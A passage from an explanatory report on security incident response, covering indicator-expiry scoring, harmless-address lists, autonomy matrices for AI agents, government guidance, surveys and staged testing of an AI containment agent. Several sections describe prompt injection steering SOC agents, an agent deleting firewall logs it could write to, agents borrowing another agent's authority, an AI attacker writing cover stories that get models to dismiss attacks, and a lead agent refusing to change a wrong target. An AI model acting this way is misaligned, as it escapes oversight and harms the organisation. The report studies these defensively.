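$t$ is the time since anyone last saw the indicator, $\tau$ is its lifetime (after which the score is zero), and $\delta$ controls the shape of the decline. With $\delta=1$, the score falls in a straight line. A smaller $\delta$ keeps the score high at first and drops it sharply near the end, while a larger one drops it sharply at first and more slowly later.

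If a company blocks every indicator with a score of at least $\theta$, a block lasts for

$$t=\tau\left(1-\frac{\theta}{\text{base}}\right)^{\delta}.$$

For the trade association's address, with a base of 80, a lifetime of 30 days, $\delta=1$ and a threshold of 50, this is $30\times0.375=11.25$ days. Other values of $\delta$ give very different results:

| $\delta$ | Score after 5 days | Score after 15 days | Block ends after |
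|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 79.8 | 72.1 | 22.4 days |
| 1 | 66.7 | 40.0 | 11.25 days |
| 2 | 47.3 | 23.4 | 4.2 days |

The base score also affects whether an indicator is blocked and for how long. With $\delta=1$, an indicator with a base score of 60 would stay blocked for only five days, and one that starts below 50 would never be blocked.

A company could set a lower threshold for alerts than for blocks, since a false alert does less harm than a false block. If it raised alerts for scores of 20 or more, it would keep monitoring the trade association's address until day 22.5.

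### Choosing the lifetime

Blocks on addresses need to expire because attackers abandon the addresses. Iklody, Wagener and colleagues (2018) explain in *Decaying Indicators of Compromise* that an internet provider may later give the same address to an honest customer, who then suffers from the old block. File fingerprints don't carry this risk, since a malicious file stays malicious. Iklody and colleagues would let fingerprints expire mainly because some detection tools can't handle millions of them.

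Companies should check the example settings in these two papers before copying them. In both papers, the example is a hostile address with a lifetime of seven days, whose score is meant to halve after 48 hours. The published $\delta$ is 0.55, but with that value the score falls only from 80 to about 72 in that time. Halving it requires a $\delta$ of about 1.8, which is close to 1/0.55, so the researchers seem to have inverted the number. With a threshold of 50, the published value would keep the block in place for 98 hours instead of 29.

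Mokaddem and colleagues make the opposite error in their test on more than 580,000 phishing web addresses from a period of almost a year. They wanted the score to halve after three days of a five-day lifetime and give $\delta$ as about 1.3, but the formula requires 0.74. In a two-month simulation, nearly 60% of the removals were correct and about 40% came while the phishing sites were still active. If the simulation used the printed value, scores fell faster than intended, which could explain some of the early removals. They also took the lifetime from the same data they tested it on, so results on new phishing sites might be worse.

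The best lifetime for an indicator may depend on the attacker. In *Adversary-Aware IOC Retention*, Jakusz (2025) compared domains and file fingerprints from three state-linked hacking groups. Domains used by the Chinese group APT10 lasted 591 days on average, while the median for the Russian group APT29 was 40 days. Jakusz adjusted MISP's formula to account for this difference. An 18-day-old APT29 domain scored 64 under the original formula and 3.25 under the adjusted one.

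That adjustment looks too strong. Half of the APT29 domains lasted at least 40 days, so a score near zero after 18 days would end the block on many that were still in use. The samples were also small, at 30 to 91 domains per group. Jakusz measured domain lifetimes from internet address records, which can show that a domain existed but not that attackers were still using it.

In *Learning When to Say Goodbye*, Tostes, Ventura and colleagues (2023) used more than a year of traffic from a real network to calculate when to stop monitoring for old indicators, weighing the harm from missed attacks against the resources that monitoring uses. Blocking an address can also disrupt honest users if the address is reassigned to them, so a company should usually stop blocking an address before it stops watching for it.

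### Blocks that renew themselves

When a MISP user reports seeing an indicator again, MISP resets its score to the base value. If someone reported another sighting of the trade association's address on day 10, the block would last until day 21.25. The longer block makes sense if the attackers are still active. But Mokaddem and colleagues note that some detection systems can report sightings automatically, and a simple match doesn't show that the traffic is hostile.

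Suppose the attackers abandon the address and a florist's website moves there. An employee tries to order flowers, the firewall blocks the connection, and the detection system reports a sighting, which returns the score to 80. If someone tries again at least once every 11 days, the block never expires. To prevent this, a company should renew a block only when other evidence connects the traffic to an attack, such as an EDR alert on the same machine. It could also set a final end date that sightings can't extend.

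MISP users can mark a sighting as a false positive. But when the project introduced the decay feature in 2019, it listed using these reports in the score as future work, so a company should check how its version handles them.

Most indicators have the opposite problem, because nobody reports seeing them. In January 2018, one MISP community of 845 organisations held 1,048,405 pieces of shared data but had recorded only 10,219 sightings, according to Iklody and colleagues. Even if every sighting concerned a different item, fewer than 1% of items had one. For the rest, the expiry date was based on the original report and a guess about the indicator's lifetime.

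### Lists of harmless addresses

Before blocking an address, a company can check it against lists of well-known services and addresses that should never be blocked, called warning lists in MISP. *Warning Lists*, from CIRCL, the Luxembourg response centre behind MISP, says that a match is a reason to review an indicator, not proof that it is harmless. The lack of a match doesn't prove that an address is safe to block either, since the relevant list may be out of date or turned off.

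MISP can apply the lists when an indicator arrives or when another product collects it for blocking. On arrival, it can reject a matching indicator or save it without marking it for detection. Saving it is usually better, because investigators can still find it later. MISP runs neither check unless administrators ask for it.

Some lists match any address that contains a certain piece of text. Such an entry for "bank.example" would also match "bank.example.attacker.test", which an attacker could set up. MISP's separate rule for matching a domain and its real subdomains is much safer for exemptions. Even a correct match may protect an attacker. The intruders in the healthcare case communicated through Cloudflare, which a list of common services could easily include.

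Lists of popular websites, the usual way to prevent mistaken blocks, miss most of the mistakes. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Indicator of Benignity*, studied complaints about blocked domains at a large security vendor whose detections feed the firewalls of more than 65,000 organisations. Between 2019 and 2024, users reported 123,491 false positives, and the vendor agreed with 98% of the reports. Popularity lists could cover at most about 38% of them. Most of the others were obscure, and 97.7% of the domains appeared in only one report.

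About half the reports came more than 120 days after the detection. Some of the domains were malicious until their owners removed the attackers' code, so an earlier expiry would have prevented those complaints. The reports can't be used to estimate how common mistakes are overall, because the vendor flags about 1.6 million new domains a day and people only report blocked websites that they try to visit.

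Liu and colleagues also built a system that uses a language model to search the web for evidence that a blocked domain has a trustworthy owner. It examined 15 million detections from two months and found such evidence for 6,571 domains. The vendor confirmed that 4,338 of these were false positives. Another 2,051 had trustworthy owners, but attackers had compromised them, and the system was wrong about the remaining 182. A company that exempted every domain with a trustworthy owner would therefore have unblocked about 2,000 websites that attackers were using. For a compromised website, a short block that ends once the owner cleans it up works better than a permanent exemption.

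### Watching first, then blocking for a limited time

Microsoft's *Indicator of compromise (IoC) overview* describes what customers can do with their own indicators in Defender. They can choose the devices to which an indicator applies and one of five actions:

- "Allow" lets the file or connection through.
- "Audit" also lets it through, but raises an alert.
- "Warn" lets the user decide whether to continue.
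- "Block execution" stops it.
- "Block and remediate" stops it and also repairs the machine, for example by quarantining the file.

"Audit" is the observe-only mode. A company could leave the trade association's address in this mode for two days to find out who uses it, although waiting may not be worthwhile if attackers are already using the address against similar companies. For certificates that identify a program's publisher, the only choices are "Allow" and "Block and remediate", so a company can't watch for a suspicious publisher without acting.

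Allowing a file or domain needs as much care as blocking one. If a company allows a file, Defender's antivirus no longer detects it, automatic investigation ignores any bad verdict on it, and no alert appears. An indicator for a domain also covers every subdomain. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the website-building service weebly.com received 2,125 false-positive reports about its subdomains, far more than any other domain. Blocking weebly.com to stop one phishing page would also block the sites of thousands of small businesses, while allowing it would let through future phishing pages hosted there.

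Defender accepts at most 15,000 indicators per customer, about 1.4% of the number the MISP community held in 2018. A company therefore can't import them all, but it could use the scores to choose the most current and reliable ones, which would also reduce mistaken blocks.

Customers can give each indicator an expiry time, after which Defender deletes it. Without one, a block stays until someone removes it. A company that copies indicators from MISP should set each one to expire on the day its score is due to fall below the threshold. Otherwise Defender could keep blocking the florist after the indicator has expired in MISP.

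## Who grants authority and who answers for it

Product settings limit what the software can do, but someone in the company still has to decide which actions it is allowed to take. Suppose an AI agent correctly detects that an intruder is using the payment system's service account, which is the account the system's software signs in with. The agent proposes disabling the account, which would lock out the intruder but might also prevent customers from paying.

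Tines, which sells automation software, argues in a sponsored Cybersecurity Dive article, *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn’t* (2026), that an agent can be right about a threat and still take an action the business has not authorised. In its example, a risk score estimates how likely it is that an account is compromised, but doesn't show whether disabling the account would delay a background task or stop every purchase, or whether the payments manager would accept either.

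### What to agree before an alert

Tines wants security teams and service owners to agree in advance when the agent may contain a threat immediately and when it needs approval. They should also decide what happens if the evidence is incomplete or the approver is away, so that silence doesn't become permission by accident. For the payment account, an agreement with invented values might look like this:

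| Question | Agreed answer |
|---|---|
| What depends on the account? | Card payments in the online shop and a nightly report for the finance department |
| How much disruption may the agent cause without approval? | Ten minutes without payments, at about $1,000 a minute |
| What evidence does it need? | Records from two systems, at least one of which outsiders can't write to |
| What may it do on weaker evidence? | Block the account's sign-ins from every machine except the two payment servers |
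| Who can approve a longer outage? | The payments manager, then a deputy, then the finance director |
| What if nobody answers? | The narrow block stays. The analyst on duty may disable the account only if the intruder is already moving money |
| How does the service recover? | Staff switch to a standby account, then check every unfinished payment |

The narrow block works because a service account normally signs in from only a few machines. It stops an intruder using the stolen password from another machine, but not one who controls a payment server.

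To recover, staff must enable the account again and, if the intruder has the password, change it on every server that uses it. They must also check payments that failed halfway, because simply repeating them could charge some customers twice.

A good recovery plan reduces the evidence the agent needs before acting alone. Suppose the agent disables a healthy payment account, and staff take 90 minutes to confirm that it is safe and restore it, at a cost of $90,000. With a standby account, payments resume after five minutes while staff investigate, and the mistake costs $5,000. If a review costs $50 and an intruder would do $50,000 of damage during the wait, then by the earlier threshold formula the agent should act alone when the probability that the account is compromised is above 64% without the standby account, or above 9% with it. The standby password should be stored away from the payment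 servers, because an intruder there could otherwise steal the passwords to both accounts.

If the payments manager refuses to accept any disruption, the company may leave an intruder in control of its payment account. An executive who answers for both payments and security should settle such disagreements before an attack.

### A table of what the AI may do

An agreement like this covers one account. To keep track of many such decisions, a company can use an autonomy matrix, a table with one row for each workflow in which an AI system's mistake would be damaging or hard to reverse. Each row records how independently the AI may act and who answers for its actions.

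The matrix has five levels of autonomy, loosely modelled on those for self-driving cars:

| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | A person does all the work | An analyst investigates a laptop and isolates it |
| Advisory | The AI recommends, and a person acts | The AI suggests isolation, and the analyst carries it out |
| Supervised | The AI acts after a person approves each action | The analyst clicks "approve", and the AI isolates the laptop |
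| Conditional | The AI acts alone within set limits, and a person handles exceptions | The AI isolates up to five laptops an hour |
| Independent | The AI acts alone, and a person audits it afterwards | The AI searches the logs whenever it needs to |

Autonomous response begins at the conditional level, so the step from supervised to conditional is the largest increase in authority.

The company sets the level separately for five classes of action:

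- **Read** covers searching logs or mailboxes.
- **Write** covers changes that the AI can undo itself, such as isolating a laptop.
- **Send** covers messages to anyone outside the team, such as a warning to a supplier.
- **Spend** covers money and paid resources, such as cloud servers for analysing malware.
- **Delete** covers removing something that the AI can't restore without a saved copy.

The strict reversibility test described earlier separates "write" from "delete", so killing a process counts as a "delete".

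When one action belongs to several classes, the most restrictive level applies. For example, if the AI may isolate a laptop without approval but needs approval to kill a suspicious program, a single command that does both has to wait. It would be better to split the command so that the AI isolates the laptop at once and then asks for approval to kill the program.

### A row for isolating laptops

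Here is a complete row with invented values:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Isolating an office laptop after a ransomware alert from the EDR software |
| Autonomy | Read: independent. Write: conditional, for up to five registered office laptops an hour. Send: advisory. Spend: manual. Delete: supervised |
| Accountable person | Maria Lind, head of the SOC |
| Gate | The analyst on duty can release any laptop. The head of the SOC or a deputy must approve a sixth laptop, or any server |
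| Remaining risk | A laptop may control a machine in the factory. The help desk phones the user within ten minutes of each isolation |
| Review and expiry | The SOC reviews the row after three wrongful isolations in 90 days or any change of AI model. It expires on 30 June 2027 |

The gate is the point where a person can approve, override or reverse an action. The accountable person decides whether the AI keeps its authority. If Lind leaves, that duty should pass to the next head of the SOC. The duty shouldn't fall on whichever analyst was on shift, because the analyst didn't choose the limits.

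If nobody renews the row, everything above the supervised level drops to supervised. This encourages managers to review old permissions, but it is risky for containment. On 1 July, the software would start waiting for approval before isolating a laptop, which it could do within seconds the day before. The company should send reminders weeks ahead and choose an expiry date when the accountable person will be at work.

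Prompt injection is a bigger problem for this row. A cautious company would keep disruptive actions at the supervised level or below whenever the AI reads text that outsiders can write. SOC agents read such text constantly, so this rule would bar them from most autonomous containment. The alternative is to set tighter limits on what the agent can do. Under the limits in this row, an attacker who deceives the agent can make it isolate at most five office laptops an hour, and only when the EDR software has also raised a ransomware alert.

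An agent that works in several workflows should have a separate identity for each, with only that workflow's permissions. Otherwise, a single identity would hold the permissions for all of them. An agent also mustn't gain authority by asking another agent to act for it. For example, an agent that may only draft firewall changes shouldn't be able to hand a draft to one that can apply it without approval.

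### The older idea behind the levels

Setting different levels of automation for different parts of a job is a much older practice than using AI agents. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each one to a different degree. For example, a SOC might automate almost all of its log searches but leave containment decisions to an analyst.

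They also describe ten levels for automating decisions. At level 1, the computer offers no help. At levels 2 to 4, it offers a full set of options, then a shorter list, then a single suggestion. At level 5, it acts if a person approves, and at level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto the action. From level 7 up, it acts alone and tells people less at each level, until at level 10 it ignores them.

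Level 6 has no direct counterpart in the five-level matrix. At this level, a SOC's software might announce that it will isolate a server in three minutes unless someone objects. If no one is awake to object, the software acts alone after a three-minute delay. The company should therefore record a veto period as conditional autonomy, because the action goes ahead without anyone's approval.

The four functions also show a weakness in sorting actions only by the power they require. An agent that may only read logs can still largely determine an analyst's decision if it chooses which records the analyst sees.

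Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wanted designers to consider automation's reliability, the consequences of its mistakes, and its effects on people's workload, situational awareness and skills. The matrix mostly covers the consequences of mistakes and whether actions can be reversed. Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, quotes a security worker whose team treats its AI as a "digital intern" and checks its work. The worker warns that people who stop practising a task won't have the skills to take over when the AI fails. A SOC could add to the matrix's isolation row a regular exercise in which analysts investigate and isolate a laptop by hand.

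### Who may change the rules

The policy check enforces the levels and limits, so anyone who can edit its rules has more power than the agent. An attacker with that access wouldn't need to deceive the agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend that system designers or operators decide when an action needs human approval, and that agents never change their own privileges.

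A good process prevents anyone from widening the AI's authority alone. Suppose an engineer wants to raise the limit from five laptops an hour to ten. The engineer writes the change and explains why it's needed. A colleague tests and approves it, and the accountable person then signs it because it gives the AI more authority. The system saves the new rules as version 42 and keeps version 41, so staff can return to it if the change causes trouble. In a SOC with only one engineer, the company's IT manager could test and approve the change instead.

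That process is too slow for a serious attack. If ransomware reaches 60 laptops at night, the on-call manager should be able to raise the limit to 100 an hour for the next four hours. The software should then restore the old limit automatically, and someone else should review the decision the next day. Without an end time, the higher limit could remain for years after everyone has forgotten why it was set.

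Staff should be able to narrow the AI's authority faster than they can widen it, since the AI may be isolating healthy machines because of a faulty detection. But an intruder with an analyst's stolen login would also want to narrow it. Each emergency restriction should therefore alert a second person and expire unless someone renews it.

### What the log has to prove

For each action, the log should record the agent's identity, the AI model, the evidence, the exact command, any human approval, the result and the version of the policy in force. Suppose the software wrongly isolates the payroll server. The log helps the company find out what to fix and who should answer for it:

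| What the log shows | What failed | Who answers for the repair |
|---|---|---|
| The policy forbade the action | The policy check, or a tool that bypasses it | The engineer or vendor responsible for the check |
| The policy allowed it because the inventory listed a test server | The inventory record | The server's owner |
| The policy allowed it although the inventory was correct | The policy | The person accountable for that row |
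| An analyst approved it, but the screen left out the server's role | The approval screen | The head of the SOC |

The log should include the inventory record as the policy check read it, because someone may correct the inventory later. Rerunning the agent won't reliably show why it acted, since it may respond differently.

A log entry also doesn't prove who was behind an action. In one of the agencies' examples, an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a purchasing agent and gains the agent's excessive privileges. The attacker then changes contracts and approves payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took the actions. To trace such an attack, investigators would need the tool's output as well as the agent's name.

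The agent shouldn't be able to edit its own record. In another example, someone tells a patching agent to "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes them because its permissions allow this. The agencies recommend running agents where they can't write to logs and requiring a person to approve every request to delete them. The policy check, rather than the agent, should therefore write the log of containment actions.

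### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

These recommendations come from guidance that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) released on 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026). CISA is one of the two American agencies that helped write it. The guidance covers AI agents in general but focuses mostly on those built on language models.

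The agencies want organisations to stop agents from taking high-impact actions without human approval. Their examples of serious errors include system resets and the deletion of critical records. They suggest requiring several agents to agree on moderate-stakes actions, and a person as well for high-stakes ones. Agreement between agents is weak protection if they all use the same model or read the same false log entry.

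The agencies also want organisations to define legal accountability and "risk ownership" in their policies, and to clearly assign responsibility for errors. This is harder when several agents share a task. If one agent plans a payment, another looks up the details and a third carries it out, it may be hard to tell which decision caused a mistake. They leave each organisation to decide who should answer for such mistakes.

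The advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is difficult to reconcile with autonomous containment. A company could reasonably call isolating an ordinary office laptop low-risk, because it affects one person and staff can undo it. The agent's permissions would have to be limited to those laptops, because an agent that could also isolate servers might be tricked into doing so, whatever its assigned task. The "non-sensitive" condition is harder to meet, since security logs often contain personal data and details that would help an attacker.

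The guidance isn't entirely consistent about how strict this limit is. The agencies restrict agents to low-risk tasks in the introduction but describe such tasks as a starting point in the conclusion. They also recommend increasing autonomy in stages and reducing it after failures. Their rules for approving high-impact actions would be largely unnecessary if agents never did anything risky. The guidance most plausibly means that a company should start with low-risk tasks, keep human approval for high-impact actions and extend autonomy only as evidence accumulates.

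In their general advice, the agencies put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency, but they don't weigh the risk of waiting against the risk of a mistaken action. Speed mainly improves efficiency when an agent answers office emails, whereas it helps contain the risk when ransomware is spreading. This is a good argument for isolating laptops automatically, but it doesn't show that a language model has to make the decision. A conventional detector and a playbook could isolate the laptop while an agent investigates the cause.

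### What GAO's options would mean

GAO's assessment, published on 20 November 2026, is addressed to "policymakers", who here include the US Congress, government agencies, standards organisations and industry. A trade association could therefore adopt one of the options without waiting for a law. The options include human authorisation for consequential actions, and several others concern oversight.

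One option is a deterministic fallback for critical security functions, meaning rule-based tools or manual procedures that take over if an AI system fails, becomes unavailable or produces results inconsistent with its purpose. For example, a SOC could keep a simple playbook for isolating laptops and test it regularly. Another option is to check the output of AI security tools before and during their use.

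The strictest option would restrict autonomous and nondeterministic AI in consequential functions until it is certified. This would affect any agent that disables accounts or isolates servers. But GAO also reports that there are no widely accepted criteria for evaluating generative AI's offensive or defensive capabilities. Without such criteria, certifiers would have little to test against, and the restriction could last a long time. Companies could still use playbooks in the meantime, with all the weaknesses of fixed rules.

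GAO also suggests sustaining the workforce's skills in current security practices. Without them, a manual fallback would exist only on paper.

### European law

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, an AI system is high-risk if its developer intends it as a safety component in the management and operation of certain critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. According to Recital 55, components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify as safety components. Software that only defends a power company's computers would therefore normally fall outside this category, even though it could interrupt the electricity supply by wrongly isolating a control system.

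The exclusion is narrow. It doesn't cover software that also regulates pressure in a gas pipeline, because that software isn't solely for cybersecurity. The exclusion also appears in a recital, which guides interpretation of the law but doesn't create a rule, and it concerns only one category of high-risk system. A product that monitors and evaluates employees' behaviour might still be high-risk under the Act's employment category.

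NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, applies to organisations it classes as "essential" or "important", which include many energy companies and hospitals. Article 20 requires EU countries to ensure that these organisations' management bodies approve the measures for managing cybersecurity risk and oversee their implementation. Countries must also make it possible to hold management bodies liable if the organisation breaches its duty to take such measures. Members of management bodies must take cybersecurity training.

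NIS2 is a directive, so each country implements it through national law. The measures that management must approve under Article 20 include incident handling and business continuity, and automatic containment affects both. The article doesn't mention autonomous response or require a board to approve each isolation. A hospital board could let the SOC choose which laptops to isolate, but it should know whether software may disconnect the booking system.

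### How many teams let AI act

Security teams use AI much more often than they let it act alone. In the SANS Institute's 2026 survey, 78% of practitioners said their organisations actively used AI for cybersecurity, up from 50% in 2025 (Bromiley). Only 7% of these users, or about 5% of all respondents, called their deployment fully autonomous. Another 27% of users described theirs as "mature production", meaning AI was part of daily operations.

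When Bromiley asked which AI decisions respondents trusted without human involvement, 49% chose classifying threats, 37% incident response and 30% confirming that a threat is real. More people trusted AI to respond to an incident than to confirm one, which is odd because responding to a false alarm is usually a mistake. Respondents may have been thinking of different kinds of response, such as opening a ticket rather than isolating a server.

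Experience also limits that trust. About two-thirds of respondents said an AI security tool had misled them at least once in the past year. Yet only 17% used the false-positive rate as a formal measure of AI performance, and 25% used the share of real threats caught. Without these figures, managers can't make an informed decision about renewing a row in the matrix.

Many organisations have no written rules to enforce. In the survey, 41% used generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy, while 39% used it informally with no policy. Among practitioners, 36% said their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 50% of leaders. Bromiley treats this as a real difference in perception, but the survey included only 57 leaders. Even with random samples, the 95% confidence interval for the 14-point gap would run from about zero to 28 points. The two groups may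 also have worked for different organisations.

The SANS Institute (2026) surveyed 536 practitioners and had 14 sponsors, including Microsoft, Google and other companies that sell security products. Bromiley states that every practitioner's organisation was using AI or planning to, but also reports that 4% had no plans to adopt it. Whichever is correct, the sample probably overstates AI adoption among companies overall.

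Tines surveyed 70 security leaders and practitioners for its *Security Hype Check*. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 64% used AI to detect threats, but only 26% used it for containment, such as isolating a machine or disabling an account. About six people (9%) said their AI was heavily integrated and could act on some decisions alone, but 91% planned to give AI more autonomy in 2027. Tines sells automation, so it would benefit if they did. It acknowledges that the answers describe only these respondents.

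*Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports a much lower adoption figure from the threat-intelligence company Flashpoint, which found that only 25% of security teams had actively deployed AI. Surveys can differ this much because "using AI" may mean anything from asking a chatbot to explain a log entry to letting an agent disable the payment account.

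## Testing a response system

Suppose a company with 2,000 office laptops wants its AI agent to isolate them without human approval. The company's autonomy matrix can record that authority but can't show whether the agent is good enough to have it. The company can test this in four stages. The agent first works through old incidents, then observes live alerts, then isolates laptops with an analyst's approval, and finally acts alone on a small group of machines.

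### Replaying old incidents

In a replay, the agent receives past alerts in their original order but can't act on them. It records which laptops it would have isolated, so staff can see who would have lost access. *Why Automated Response Needs a Safety Harness* (Archer, 2026), a post from the security company Abnormal AI, recommends testing new sign-in rules on the past 30 days to find the legitimate users they would have blocked. Thirty days would miss work that happens once a quarter, so a company with older logs should use them.

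The replay has to use the company's records as they stood at the time. If staff have since corrected a wrong inventory entry, today's copy would hide the mistake the agent would have made. One run may not be enough, because Canale found that Gemini 4 can vary its answers even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

Settings look better on the incidents engineers used to tune them than on new ones. In Canale's simulated company, tuned detection rules found 85% of attacks of types that existed during tuning but only 22% of attacks of types added later. Engineers should therefore set aside the most recent few months of incidents and test on them only when the settings are final.

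Replaying an old incident can't show how the attacker would have reacted to the agent's actions. If the agent would have isolated a laptop at 09:25, the log entries after 09:25 record events that the isolation might have prevented. Old incident records also leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

### Observing live alerts

In the second stage, the agent records its decisions on live alerts while analysts respond as usual. This shows staff whether the agent can handle late logs, missing records and busy periods. Analysts should decide before they see the agent's answer, so that it doesn't influence their decisions and inflate the rate of agreement.

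Disagreements between an agent and an analyst need investigation before anyone counts them as errors. In the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, analysts' final verdicts matched the agent's on 67% of 108 tickets. In seven of the mismatches, the agent labelled the alert malicious and the analyst labelled it benign. The researchers found one clear mistake by the agent among the seven and considered the other six judgement calls.

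In another 26 tickets, the agent was uncertain and the analyst closed the alert as benign. Fifteen of these concerned Cloudflare Tunnel, which students often use on their own devices. The analysts were probably right about most of them, but the intruders in the healthcare attack described earlier used the same service. A SOC should inspect a few such machines instead of automatically scoring the analyst as correct. The 67% is also weak evidence of the agent's general accuracy, because analysts chose which tickets to give the agent and saw its drafts before deciding.

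Observation can't test the isolation itself. The agent may choose the right laptop and then send a command that fails.

### Approving each isolation

In the third stage, the agent isolates real laptops after an analyst approves each request. Staff can measure how long isolation takes and check that they can reverse it. They should also confirm that each laptop has left the network. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* assumed that every command worked, but some never ran because the monitoring system's queues were full.

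As with Claude Code users' 97% approval rate, a low refusal rate alone doesn't show whether analysts are careful. To test this, a SOC can occasionally insert a request to isolate a laptop that staff know is healthy, with the command disabled. If analysts approve most of these requests, their approvals are poor evidence that the agent is right.

Testers learn nothing at this stage about attacks for which the agent never requests isolation. Waiting for approval also keeps them from seeing faults that appear only at full speed, such as the agent isolating 30 laptops in a minute.

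### Acting alone on 100 laptops

The company now lets the agent isolate up to five machines an hour in a group of 100 laptops. The company should choose the group at random from ordinary office laptops instead of using volunteers from the IT department, who could fix problems that would stop a sales clerk from working. Isolating any of the other 1,900 laptops still requires approval, and those laptops serve as a comparison.

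Staff can now measure how much working time people lose and see how they react. In the cyber-range trial, simulated users at first turned machines back on after the defending software shut them down. A real clerk might use a USB stick to move files from an isolated laptop to a colleague's.

A group of 100 laptops may go months without a real attack, so staff need to stage harmless mock attacks. The group is also too small to show what happens when a faulty detection flags all 2,000 laptops at once, so the SOC should test the cap and the stop switch separately, with simulated alerts for the whole company.

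### Measures that improve at each other's expense

The company should choose its measures before the trial starts. It can improve each of these by making something else worse:

| Measure | Definition | An easy way to improve it | What gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful containments | Healthy laptops isolated, as a number and as a share of all isolations | Isolate only in unmistakable cases | More missed attacks |
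| Missed attacks | Share of compromised laptops that the software never isolates | Isolate on weak evidence | More wrongful containments |
| Time to containment | Time from the first malicious activity until the laptop is off the network | Act on the first alert | More wrongful containments |
| Time to release | Time from a wrongful isolation until the user has access again | Release every laptop after ten minutes | Infected laptops reconnect |
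| Business hours lost | Working time that users lose to isolations | Block single connections instead | Attackers keep their other routes |
| Share escalated | Share of alerts that the software passes to a person | Dismiss doubtful alerts | More missed attacks |
| Approvals reversed | Share of approved isolations that staff later undo as mistakes | Stop reviewing approved isolations | Mistakes last longer |

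A count of mistakes is not very informative without how long they last. Ten wrongful isolations of six minutes each cause one hour of lost work in total, while a single one that goes unnoticed for an eight-hour workday causes eight.

Average response times can mislead because they leave out missed attacks. The 8.9-minute median for automatic response in Canale's simulation covered only the 17 attacks that the software contained. A better measure is the share of all attacks contained within, say, 30 minutes, because it counts missed attacks as failures.

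*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four AI models, all now old, on 40 simulated incidents each. GPT-5.2 was the fastest, acting on average at about step 4 of 15, and it contained at least one wrong target in 33 incidents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until about step 11 and contained a wrong target in only 18 incidents, but it contained nothing in 15.

The benchmark's overall score deducts points for wrong containments, up to a limit, but deducts nothing for letting an attack continue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score of the four models despite making wrong containments in the fewest incidents. DeepSeek 3.2 had the highest score and made wrong containments in 26 incidents.

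A run can also score well despite a serious mistake. In one test in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), an analyst agent identified the compromised machine, but the lead agent had contained a different one and refused to change the target. The run still scored 0.71. Testers should therefore report each measure separately and check which machine the software isolated, rather than rely on its report.

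### How many clean cases a claim needs

Suppose the agent isolates $n$ laptops and makes no mistakes. If its true error rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\quad\text{which gives}\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. About 300 clean cases support a claim of "below 1%", and 3,000 support "below 0.1%". At 25 isolations a month, the company would need one year for the first claim and ten years for the second. If one of the 300 isolations was a mistake, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

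A response system has to be tested on the kind of case the claim is about. Three hundred correct isolations are evidence about wrongful containment, but a claim about missed attacks needs 300 real or staged attacks. In the sample of 93 emails behind Bono's phishing trial, only 11 were malicious. Microsoft's agent caught all 11 and raised no false alarms, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 24%. (The approximation gives 27% because it is rough for so few cases.) In Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples, precision and the share of malicious emails caught were both about 80%.

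The cases also have to be independent. *SIR-Bench* derives its 794 test cases from 129 incident patterns. If an agent handled every version of a pattern equally well or badly, a perfect result would support an error rate below 2.3%, not below 0.4%. Similarly, 40 correct isolations during one ransomware outbreak are closer to one independent case than to 40.

Choosing the best of many results weakens the evidence further. If a company tried 20 settings that each made mistakes in 1% of cases, about one of them would probably get through 300 cases without a mistake by luck.

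Canale's recommended detection system shows that a clean test record may not hold in new conditions. In three simulated worlds, the language model's verdict determined whether analysts saw 25 detected attacks, and the model hid none of them. A clean record over 25 cases puts an upper bound of about 12% on the rate at which the model hides attacks. In three new worlds, the same model hid 4 of 23 attacks, or 17%. Chance may explain part of the difference, but attacks within a simulated world also share its conditions, so the first 25 attacks provided less evidence than 25 independent cases would have.

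### What weakens an old result

The calculation assumes that future cases resemble the ones in the test. A model update can break this assumption even when the vendor intends it as an improvement. Canale trained a small model to judge alerts, and it wrongly dismissed 36% of alerts about types of attack it hadn't seen. Further training with a different method raised that share in all six runs, to between 43% and 86%. A second round of the original training lowered it to 13%. The company should keep a fixed set of test cases and rerun them after every change. Canale proposes a nightly test that fails if any measure is more than three standard deviations worse than usual.

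Changes to the network can also make a response system perform worse. In the cyber-range trial, adding simulated office workers more than doubled one agent's total costs against one type of attacker, mainly because ordinary work set off false alerts. A company that tested its agent over a quiet summer might see a similar rise when staff return in September. Growth can have an effect too. When Canale multiplied the simulated company's people and traffic by ten, the share of attacks that one system found, with a limit of ten false alarms a day, fell from 62% to 32%.

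Attackers can also learn what the agent misses. Canale had an AI attacker write cover stories into fields such as command lines, see the agent's verdict and try again. The attacker got Gemini 3.1 flash-lite to dismiss 22% of the attacks on the first attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 dismissed 17% on the first attempt and no more in the next three. These figures exclude attacks that the models dismissed without any cover story. A test that uses each attack only once would miss what an attacker gains by retrying, so staged attacks should include an attacker who adapts to the agent's decisions.

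### Finding out which laptops were infected

Most of the measures in the table depend on knowing which laptops were compromised. The EDR software records this, but its record can be wrong. The Hacker News' *AI Decision Models and Their Impact on AI SOC Platforms* (16 October 2026) reports that the EDR software had already marked 51% of infected machines as "mitigated", meaning the threat had been dealt with.

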